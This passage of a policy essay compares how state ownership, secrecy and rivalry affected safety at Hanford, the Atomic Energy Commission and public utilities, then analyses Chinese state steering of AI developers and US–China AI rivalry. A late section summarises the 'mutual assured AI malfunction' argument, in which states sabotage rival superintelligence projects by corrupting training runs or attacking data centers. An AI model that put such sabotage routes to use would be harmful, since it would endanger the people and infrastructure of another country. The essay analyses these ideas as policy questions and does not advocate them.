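They attribute the gap to politics. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a town's utility has to persuade elected officials to raise rates. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot credibly threaten to shut down the US Navy. Public bodies can also ask legislators for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, did successfully for its Tellico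 Dam after losing in court. A regulator would have similar trouble with a state-owned AI developer, and perhaps with a private one whose models the military could not do without.

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatization "could be a solution, but it has to be put in context." Stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work. The results are only a rough guide to a national AI project, because local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants. A town short of money may put off repairs, but a national project would have plenty of money and much more political protection.

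### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Profit can also tempt an owner to neglect safety. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set prices meant to cover the utilities' costs, but the new owners depended on selling power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would cut corners on safety.

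In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at the sold reactors and at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes improvements that all reactors shared. The sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

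The study tests the effect of the profit motive rather than state ownership, because most of the sellers were private companies too, even though Americans call them public utilities. It shows that profit can favor safety when an accident stops production, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. An AI developer has the same reason to avoid failures that drive customers away. But longer safety tests can reduce its sales, and a model can keep earning money while it harms people who have never paid for it. The reactors also had an independent regulator with inspectors at every plant. None of them melted down in those years, so the study could measure only lesser problems.

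### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. The explosion might heat the nearby air until nitrogen nuclei fused. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the next layer of air, the reaction could spread around the planet. But very hot air also loses energy as radiation, so the reaction would die out if it lost more energy than it released.

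Bethe and his colleagues concluded that the energy losses would exceed the gains. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. They still found that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started," as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

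The margin was smallest at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb of the time could heat enough air to that temperature. Doing so would have taken well over a thousand tons of bomb material, even if all its energy had gone into the air, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The people who checked the danger were also building the bomb. Bethe's reasoning persuaded the project's scientific leaders to continue, and General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, went ahead with the test in July 1945. No known record shows that they put the question to the president or Congress. Teller later wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier calculations had gone further beyond known facts.

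In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry about a planned underwater test. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Later work supported the bomb makers' physics. In 1979, two weapons scientists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

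The Manhattan Project considered this danger and reached the right answer, but nobody independent of the project could check that answer or decide whether the remaining doubt was acceptable.

### Plutonium at Hanford

The plutonium for that first bomb came from Hanford, in Washington state. The government owned the site, and the chemical company DuPont ran it during the war. Reactors turned part of their uranium fuel into plutonium, and workers dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that settled on pastures. According to CDC's *HTDS Guide*, most of the people exposed got most of their dose from drinking contaminated milk. The iodine collects in the thyroid gland, where its radiation can cause cancer.

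Waiting before dissolving the fuel would have prevented most of the releases, because half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, leaving about one part in 4,000 after 96 days. But the bomb makers wanted the plutonium urgently, so in the early years workers often processed fuel that had cooled for only a few days, as the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* explains.

*Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb, 1993) used the plants' daily records to reconstruct how much iodine-131 escaped. For comparison, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released about 15 curies of iodine-131 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity).

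| Year | Iodine-131 released, in curies |
|---|---|
| 1944 (December) | 2,139 |
| 1945 | 555,089 |
| 1946 | 96,284 |
| 1947 | 31,848 |

Hanford's neighbors knew nothing about this. ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate secret radiation experiments, found that DuPont, the private contractor, had proposed a practice evacuation during the war. Groves, acting for the state, refused because it would have ruined the project's security. In 1946, a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture official to measure iodine in farm animals without telling their owners why.

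The public found out in February 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents at activists' request. A federal study that ended in 2002 did not find more thyroid disease among people who received higher doses. But for four decades people could not protect themselves, and outside scientists could not study the danger. In 1949, Hanford's staff did not yet know that milk was the main route of exposure.

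### When the pressure eased, and when it returned

In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over Hanford from the Army and reviewed safety. Its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." By 1949, according to ACHRE, daily iodine releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak. The state still owned Hanford and kept its work secret, so neither ownership nor secrecy can explain the fall.

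The plants kept up their wartime pace for months after Japan surrendered. Heeb's monthly figures show that iodine releases peaked in October 1945, at 92,066 curies, and that about 60 percent of the iodine released by the end of 1947 escaped after August 1945.

The releases then fell to 261 curies in December 1947, less than 0.3 percent of the peak. Managers had begun to let the fuel cool for longer, probably partly because they better understood the hazard. Hanford did not begin to install filters until 1948, and the Army's shutdown of one of the three reactors in 1946 could account for only a small part of the drop. Most of the drop came before the AEC took over, so the agency deserves only part of the credit.

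Some of the risk returned after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they released, so on December 3 Hanford deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers that normally cleaned the exhaust turned off. This experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine, almost certainly more than Hanford released on any other day, including during the war. Measurements on nearby vegetation reached up to 400 times the level then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Officials wanted to gather intelligence, not make plutonium faster, but fear of a rival had again led them to drop a precaution.

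Iodine releases never returned to their wartime level, although the arms race became far more intense. ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* gives a total of 740,000 curies, so only about 55,000 came after 1947. The reason may be that a longer wait before processing the fuel delays the first batch of plutonium but does not reduce the amount produced each year, since new fuel keeps joining the queue. Cutting the wait was therefore most valuable when the goal was to have the first bomb as soon as possible.

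Secrecy did harm even when it saved no time. In 1954 Hanford's managers considered closing parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of radioactive contamination. A warning would not have slowed production, but they published no figures or warnings about the fish for many years, partly to hide how much plutonium they were making and partly to avoid bad publicity.

### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

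Private companies owned most of the commercial reactors, so the AEC's troubles with civilian nuclear power were not a failure of state ownership. In 1954 Congress told the agency to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the country had no immediate need for more electricity. Officials mainly feared losing prestige to other countries. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" that could draw energy-poor countries to the Soviet side.

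This affected how the AEC judged safety. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth. The agency let companies start building reactors before answering every safety question. Its officials knew that this was debatable but saw no other way to develop nuclear power quickly.

In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety advisers had reservations, but the agency granted a construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though the accident did not harm the public.

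By 1974 even the nuclear industry's supporters wanted a separate regulator, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the job. One reason was that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) damaged credibility made its safety assurances less useful to them. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) described splitting the AEC as a response to criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting it. The energy crisis also helped the bill, since President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop all sources of energy.

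President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened the following January, and the agency that took over research and weapons production became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A government that owned shares in AI developers and also decided which models they could release would have a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

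Separating the two jobs did not by itself make nuclear power safe. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the new regulator opened. The law also let the agency that ran the weapons sites keep regulating most of them. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst later called the Energy Department's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. Much of that waste was older than the split, so it cannot show how well the department regulated itself afterward.

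### Ownership, secrecy and rivalry

The cases combine the three possible causes in different ways, which makes it easier to judge each one.

| Case | Owner | Secret | Fear of a rival | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants, hospitals and water utilities | Public and private | No | None | Public owners did slightly worse |
| Hanford in 1945 | State | Yes | High | Very large releases |
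| Hanford in 1947 | State | Yes | Lower | Releases fell by 94% |
| The Green Run | State | Yes | High again | Officials dropped normal precautions for an experiment |
| AEC reactor licensing | Mostly private | Mostly no | High, but over prestige | A permit despite safety advisers' doubts |

Ownership seems to matter less to safety than urgency or secrecy. Urgency mattered much more than ownership at Hanford, and in the AEC's case it affected the safety of reactors the state did not own. Secrecy kept people from noticing mistakes and objecting to them, and it could do the same at an AI developer whose safety research the government had classified.

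A few famous cases can't show how much each cause matters in general. Writers often discuss Hanford because so much went wrong there, while state programs that avoided accidents get less attention. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s under state ownership, in secrecy and in competition with the Soviet Union, and it says it has never had a reactor accident. A small Army reactor exploded in Idaho in 1961, killing the three servicemen working on it. Both services belonged to the same government and faced the same rival, so training and management must also matter a great deal.

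Private companies have caused disasters without any race between states. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Listing only state failures therefore makes public ownership look worse than it is.

Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding failures. Before 1986, nobody outside the program could have counted Hanford's iodine releases as a failure. ACHRE learned of several hundred deliberate releases of radioactive material at various sites between 1944 and the 1960s, many of them secret. Other programs may have undisclosed failures. Survival can also make a past risk look smaller than it was, because nobody would have been left to record the mistake if the atmosphere had caught fire.

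### Where frontier AI differs

The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere could compare the energy gained with the energy lost, assume the worst for every uncertain number and still find a margin of safety. No theory of AI allows a similar calculation, and safety tests are less conclusive. Checks by people outside the project are therefore more important for AI, although those people will find it harder to reach a firm answer.

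Clean-air inspectors also know which pollutants to measure and what levels are too high. AI regulators have few such agreed limits, so a state-owned developer could meet every rule and still be dangerous.

Hanford's fuel became safer just by being left to cool, but an AI model doesn't become safer by sitting on a server. Delays may also matter for longer with AI. At Hanford, the delay from longer cooling mattered much less once the first bombs existed. But each AI model can help build the next, so delays at every step could add up, and a government that feared a rival might be tempted to skip the precautions each time.

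## China's steering of its developers, and how each government reads the other

China is the AI rival that American officials fear most. Its government could take over a developer far more easily than the US government could, but it has left the leading ones under private management. The Cairo Review calls this "steering before seizure." Chinese officials already have many ways to influence a company, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

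### How the state steers

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the ones it should not answer, many of them political. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Like release control in the United States, registration does not cover training or models that a company uses only internally.

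Chinese governments also supply computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers for companies to buy it. According to The Cairo Review, the current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing power and a national system for monitoring and distributing it. The agency that oversees the central government's companies is pressing them to build more computing capacity. A developer that is short of chips has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who distribute computing power.

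State enterprises can be investors, customers and suppliers at once. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, has a 26 billion yuan fund (about $3.9 billion) that has made 58 investments, roughly three-quarters of them in AI, quantum computing and robotics, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). In 2025 China Mobile organized 21 of the companies it had invested in into a "fleet" to work on its own AI services. When it invested in the developer Moonshot, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences expected the deal to give Moonshot steadier computing power and access to hundreds of millions of users, according to Cheng's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026).

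Golden shares give officials a seat inside a company for very little money. In 2021 a state-owned firm took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a board seat. The state-owned firm's backers included the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up. These arrangements began as a way to supervise news and video, but ByteDance now trains some of China's most popular AI models.

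The state also limits where people and companies can go. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid traveling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. When Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, China's commerce ministry announced a review within days. The two companies have since separated, and Manus has raised $500 million, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Moonshot is dropping its Cayman Islands holding company before it lists in Hong Kong, according to the investment research site Sacra.

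This steering sometimes slows developers down. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, the Financial Times reported. A month earlier, the newspaper reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the training failed.

### Who owns shares, and with what rights

The main state investor is the National AI Fund, which the industry and finance ministries launched in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). It has never published a list of its investments. On October 19, 2026, an industry ministry official said the fund had backed some high-quality projects but did not name them. Sina found about 16 of the fund's investments in company registries and news reports. The disclosed amounts total about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund.

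One of them is DeepSeek, which took outside money for the first time in June 2026. The fund paid about 980 million yuan for a 0.28 percent stake. It got much better terms than other outside investors, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which cited The Information and could not confirm the report. The others had to invest through a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. The fund owns its shares directly, can vote them and can sell at any time.

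But 0.28 percent of the votes is too small a share to decide anything. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, or 40 percent of the money raised, according to Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A state chip fund did not lead the round, although some had expected it to. Its money went in indirectly through the National AI Fund, in which it is the only outside investor.

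Two state phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, joined DeepSeek's second round in the fall. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money in a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. That works out to about 1.3 percent of the company, several times the National AI Fund's share.

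| Developer | Public bodies known to hold shares | Size of the holding | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI Fund | 0.28% when it invested | Votes; free to sell |
| | China Mobile, China Telecom | About 1.3% for China Mobile, held indirectly | Undisclosed |
| Moonshot | National AI Fund, China Mobile, funds from Beijing and Shanghai | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alibaba | A fund linked to the internet regulator | 1% of a media subsidiary in 2023; no large stake known in the parent | A seat on the subsidiary's board |
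| Zhipu | Funds from Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu | Undisclosed before its listing | Probably ordinary votes |

Alibaba's parent company is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and a group of its senior managers can nominate most of the directors. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, raised money from local governments before it went public in January 2026. Caixin Global (2025) names investors owned by several cities, and DIGITIMES adds a development company from Beijing's technology district. Hong Kong generally requires investors to give up special rights when a company lists, so these investors probably now have the same votes per share as other shareholders.

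The clearest evidence of what the National AI Fund asks for comes from Kling, a video-generation business outside this group. In August 2026 the fund invested 1.4 billion yuan in Kling for a stake of about 1.14 percent. According to TMTPost's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元*, the fund and a private investor that joined on the same day both got the right to sell their shares back. That right protects an investor's money but gives no say over what the company builds.

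The state's shareholdings explain little of its influence over developers. Officials can delay a chatbot's registration or redirect chip supplies whether or not the state owns shares in the developer. A stake may still matter because it shows other investors, banks and local officials that the central government wants the company to succeed.

The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider formal nationalization only in exceptional conditions. These could include an indispensable developer resisting guidance, a model causing a serious security or political incident, a war over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, or developers moving too much of their computing or ownership abroad. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licenses and direct instructions.

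### What does the Chinese state want?

Some American officials and analysts think China is racing to build AGI. The congressional commission that proposed an American AGI program in November 2024 did so partly for this reason. Chinese policy offers some support for this view. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China a leading center of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing AGI. The state has also invested in people who want to build it. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's first goal in 2025.

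Others think the government mainly wants to use AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Cairo Review treats this plan as evidence that Beijing sees AI as a way to improve factories, services and government, rather than something to confine to a weapons program.

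The state's investments mostly fit the second view and also show a strong concern for self-sufficiency. Of the China Internet Investment Fund's 36 known AI projects, 13 are in chips, nine in robots and only six in large models. Four of the 21 companies in China Mobile's fleet are model companies. The money is less one-sided than the number of projects, because DeepSeek and Kling alone account for about 44 percent of the National AI Fund's known investment. But Kling generates video, and DeepSeek's share is only about 18 percent.

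China's slow spending is also evidence against an all-out race. The entire National AI Fund is worth less than Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would be unlikely to leave most of the fund unspent for almost two years or tell companies to stop buying good chips. It might do both if it expected a long race and wanted to build its own chip industry first, and it could also have secret programs. Private investors provided most of the roughly 105 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in the fall, so the state did not need to pay for DeepSeek's computing.

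This evidence most plausibly means that Beijing wants a strong AI industry that does not depend on the United States, but that it has not committed to reaching AGI first. It could later decide to race for AGI, and the companies it has supported would then be useful. American officials have to plan for that possibility, and Chinese officials have to make similar plans about Washington.

### The security dilemma

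When one state protects itself, it can make another feel less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The second state then protects itself too, which seems to confirm the first one's fears. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma worsens when attacking is easier than defending, because waiting is then dangerous. It also worsens when states cannot distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, which is a problem with frontier AI. Anthropic's partners use Mythos to defend their own software, and by June 2026, according to reports cited in The Cairo Review, the NSA was using it to look for flaws in Chinese networks.

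How much a measure alarms a rival depends on what else could explain it. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Washington is seeking military dominance through AI, and then sees a new American measure. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to invented numbers.

| What Beijing sees | How likely if Washington seeks dominance | How likely if it does not | Belief afterward, starting at 20% | Belief afterward, starting at 60% |
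|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan for a power plant | 50% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Very strict security at developers | 90% | 60% | 27% | 69% |
| A secret project that merges the developers | 90% | 10% | 69% | 93% |

Seeing strict security raises Beijing's belief only from 20 percent to about 27 percent, or (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), because a peaceful government would often want strict security too. A secret merger is much harder to explain as peaceful.

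Beijing's starting belief matters as much as the measure. If Beijing already sees a 60 percent chance that a project is military, strict security raises its estimate to 69 percent. A merged project raises the estimate to the same level from a starting point of 20 percent. An already suspicious government can therefore read an ordinary precaution as a sign of a military project.

### Which forms should alarm a rival most

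The forms of state involvement can be ranked by how military they look and by how much a foreign government can see of them.

| Form, from most to least alarming | What a foreign government can see | How military it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization through a merged project | Chip orders, power use and missing researchers | Very |
| Military or intelligence procurement | Often the contract, rarely the use | Very |
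| Directed research in secret | Nothing until it leaks | Very, if it concerns codes or weapons |
| Release control that excludes foreigners | The whole restriction | Somewhat |
| Strict security mandate | Guards and clearances, but not the work | Somewhat |
| Equity stake or golden share | Usually the size, sometimes the rights | Slightly |
| Subsidy or loan guarantee | Usually the sum and the purpose | Slightly |

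A rival cannot react to a program it has not noticed, but it may imagine the worst about one it can only partly see. DeepSeek shows how little the public can see of a Chinese developer. It never announced its first funding round and has no regular duty to disclose its finances. Some of the best public evidence of its valuation came from a luggage maker that had to report a small indirect investment in DeepSeek to the stock exchange, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

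### How the two governments have reacted

China's reaction to American military contracts fits the ranking, but most of the evidence for that reaction comes from analysts. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts concluded from Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon and from Anthropic engineers' work at the NSA that AI had become a core strategic capability for Washington, and that Washington would not let a company's values override its security needs. The article does not quote a Chinese official saying this or show that Beijing started a program in response.

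Chip controls drew a much clearer official response, although they look less military than a contract with an intelligence agency. The United States tightened its controls on December 2, 2024. The next day, China's commerce ministry cited national security and banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. A rival reacts to the direct harm a measure does to it as well as to what the measure reveals, and the ranking leaves out that harm. Chip controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers from the start, while a Pentagon contract does them no immediate harm.

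Chip controls have also changed which chips Chinese developers use. The researcher Cheng interviewed cited DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei chips as an example of how state capital could reduce dependence on foreign technology.

The release restrictions of June 2026 helped Chinese developers of open models, at least in their advertising. The Cairo Review predicts that Chinese officials will see the Fable 5 shutdown less as a safety dispute than as further evidence that American developers are part of a national-security system.

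In the United States, Chinese state funding has caused less alarm than capable models and military links. In July 2026 Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, which came close to the best American ones and set off a fall in technology shares. The National AI Fund helped lead the $3.5 billion investment that followed. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), but the complaint was not about the fund's investment.

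Several local governments owned shares in Zhipu when the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to the company in January 2025. The department said it did so because Zhipu's research helped modernize China's military, which Zhipu denied.

Commentators have paid more attention to the money. Fortune (2026) contrasted the state-backed capital behind some of China's biggest AI funding rounds with the private capital behind American ones. The trade writer Park (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s $3.5 Billion Round Tripled Its Valuation in Six Months*, saw the fund's role in Moonshot as part of a coordinated consolidation of Chinese frontier AI, and said the planning agency was blocking American capital at the same time. The fund's behavior does not fully support the claim of coordinated consolidation. It has bought small stakes in competing developers, whose largest investors have included private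 companies such as Tencent and Meituan.

### Do they mistake steering for militarization?

The Cairo Review claims that each government sees the other's gradual measures as proof of a military program. American analysts often treat Chinese developers as effectively nationalized, while Chinese analysts see American developers as part of a weapons effort. This gives each government a reason to work more closely with its own developers.

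In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled," about 15 months before the National AI Fund bought its first shares. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but the description shows how easily Americans can draw conclusions about one company from China's general controls.

The two sides may not be equally mistaken. Anthropic had engineers at the NSA, and the Pentagon uses Claude, so Chinese analysts are exaggerating real ties. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved with the military. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official's evidence was not public.

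Open models make it harder for a foreign government to tell whether a Chinese developer is helping the military. Reuters found references to DeepSeek in Chinese military purchasing documents in 2025, but anyone can download the company's models, so the People's Liberation Army's use of one does not by itself show whether DeepSeek helped.

### Would a rival sabotage a bid for dominance?

*The Manhattan Trap* cites the danger that a rival would attack a superintelligence project as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

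Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with superintelligence might disarm everyone else, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone, so other powers have a reason to interfere in either case. They could begin by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, attack a data center's power supply or cooling through its computers, and finally bomb the building. Because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect, no state could expect to finish a bid for dominance undisturbed. In their view, a state that understood this would not make the bid.

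They want governments to make the arrangement safer by explaining in advance what would provoke each step, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals check that a project is not a bid for dominance. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because rivals would soon notice it.

This kind of threat works only if the country making it can see what it is trying to prevent. Suppose Beijing estimates that American dominance would do it 100 units of harm and that sabotage would have a 40 percent chance of success. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that sabotage would start a war that did it 60 units of harm. The expected harm from sabotage is then 18, and the expected benefit is 40 multiplied by the chance that Washington is about to achieve dominance. Beijing should attack only if it puts that chance above 45 percent.

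If Beijing treated the beliefs in the Bayes table as estimates of this chance, a starting belief of 20 percent would stay below the threshold under strict security, while a starting belief of 60 percent would already be above it. A state might therefore sabotage a commercial training run it had misunderstood, or ignore a real bid that looked commercial. Satellite photographs would not show an algorithm that made training much cheaper.

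A rival may also have no clear moment to attack. Models improve gradually, and developers already use them for their own research. Each new step may look too small to justify an attack, so the rival could wait until it was too late. An attack might only delay the developer, which can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to other data centers. A state might also prefer to steal the model.

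The nuclear comparison has a deeper weakness. Mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike because the victim can still retaliate. Sabotage is useful only if it comes first, so it encourages states to act early in a crisis, when they have the least information.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that states do not need certainty to be deterred. A government that saw even a modest chance of losing its largest data centers might hesitate, and spies inside a developer might learn more than satellites could. The argument is a persuasive warning that an open bid for dominance would be dangerous, but it is a weak foundation for lasting peace because it depends on each side judging correctly what the other is building.

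### Could state involvement lead to an agreement?

The same powers that make a government look threatening could also help it keep a promise. For example, a government that controls the supply of chips can enforce a limit on training for every developer on its territory. China already has more of these powers than the United States.

Registration in China and voluntary testing in the United States both focus on models close to release, so neither would let one country confirm that the other had stopped a training run. A promise to give notice before releasing a model would be the easiest to check, since a foreign government could see whether a model had appeared without it. Such notice would be useful for warning about cyberattacks, but it would hardly slow the race to develop models internally.

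A government's restraint also helps an agreement only if the other side can see it, unlike the secret pause in encryption research.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, with talks on frontier AI under consideration. The Cairo Review attributes the prospect of talks mainly to Mythos. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly going to lead the American side, and Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest allies, was rumored to be taking part for China. Cai's presence would have meant Xi was personally involved.

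The article proposed a narrow agenda that included tests for dangerous abilities, advance notice of risky releases, protection of model weights and a way to communicate in a crisis. It predicted that the race would continue and that the two governments would reach little more than a few understandings about disasters and terrorists. It also predicted that Washington would see sharing safety methods as giving away technology, and that Beijing would see safety rules as a way to hold China back. The White House's later steps toward a hotline for AI incidents fit this forecast.

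The two governments had reached one modest agreement before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both already wanted this, so they gave up little by agreeing. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Endorsing cooperation is easier than limiting one's own developers, but it would make a complete refusal to negotiate harder to explain.

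OpenAI's Christopher Lehane has suggested an American-led system that might include China, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. The Cairo Review supports the idea because China would probably treat safety discussions as containment if it were left out of all of them. Including China would give the two governments a place to ask about a suspicious project before deciding to match or sabotage it, though it would not make China trust the inspectors.

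### The four tests in China

Developers in China still make most of the decisions that set the pace of development. Liang has kept control of DeepSeek and decides what it researches, while the state's powers over chips, computing and registration affect how quickly he can do it. Officials have used these powers both to help developers and to make them accept slower hardware.

A Chinese developer that loses to American rivals can still have a large domestic business, especially since the government keeps many American services out. The harm to the state would depend on its aims. If the state mainly wants AI in factories and offices, it can do well with models a few months behind the best. If it comes to believe that AGI would give the United States military dominance, second place could look like a disaster, and American talk of dominance makes that belief more likely.

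The Chinese public would bear most of the harm from an AI accident in China, though a widely downloaded model could also harm people elsewhere. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they fear disorder, which is partly why they have strict rules for chatbots. Those rules are better designed to catch forbidden political answers than dangerous experiments inside a developer. Censorship would also make an accident easier to hide, so officials are under less pressure to prevent one.

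Foreign governments, most of all the United States, are already responding with chip controls and restrictions on particular companies. China has answered with export bans and support for its own chipmakers. The two governments are therefore competing over the supplies developers need, while companies in both countries still decide most of what to train and when.
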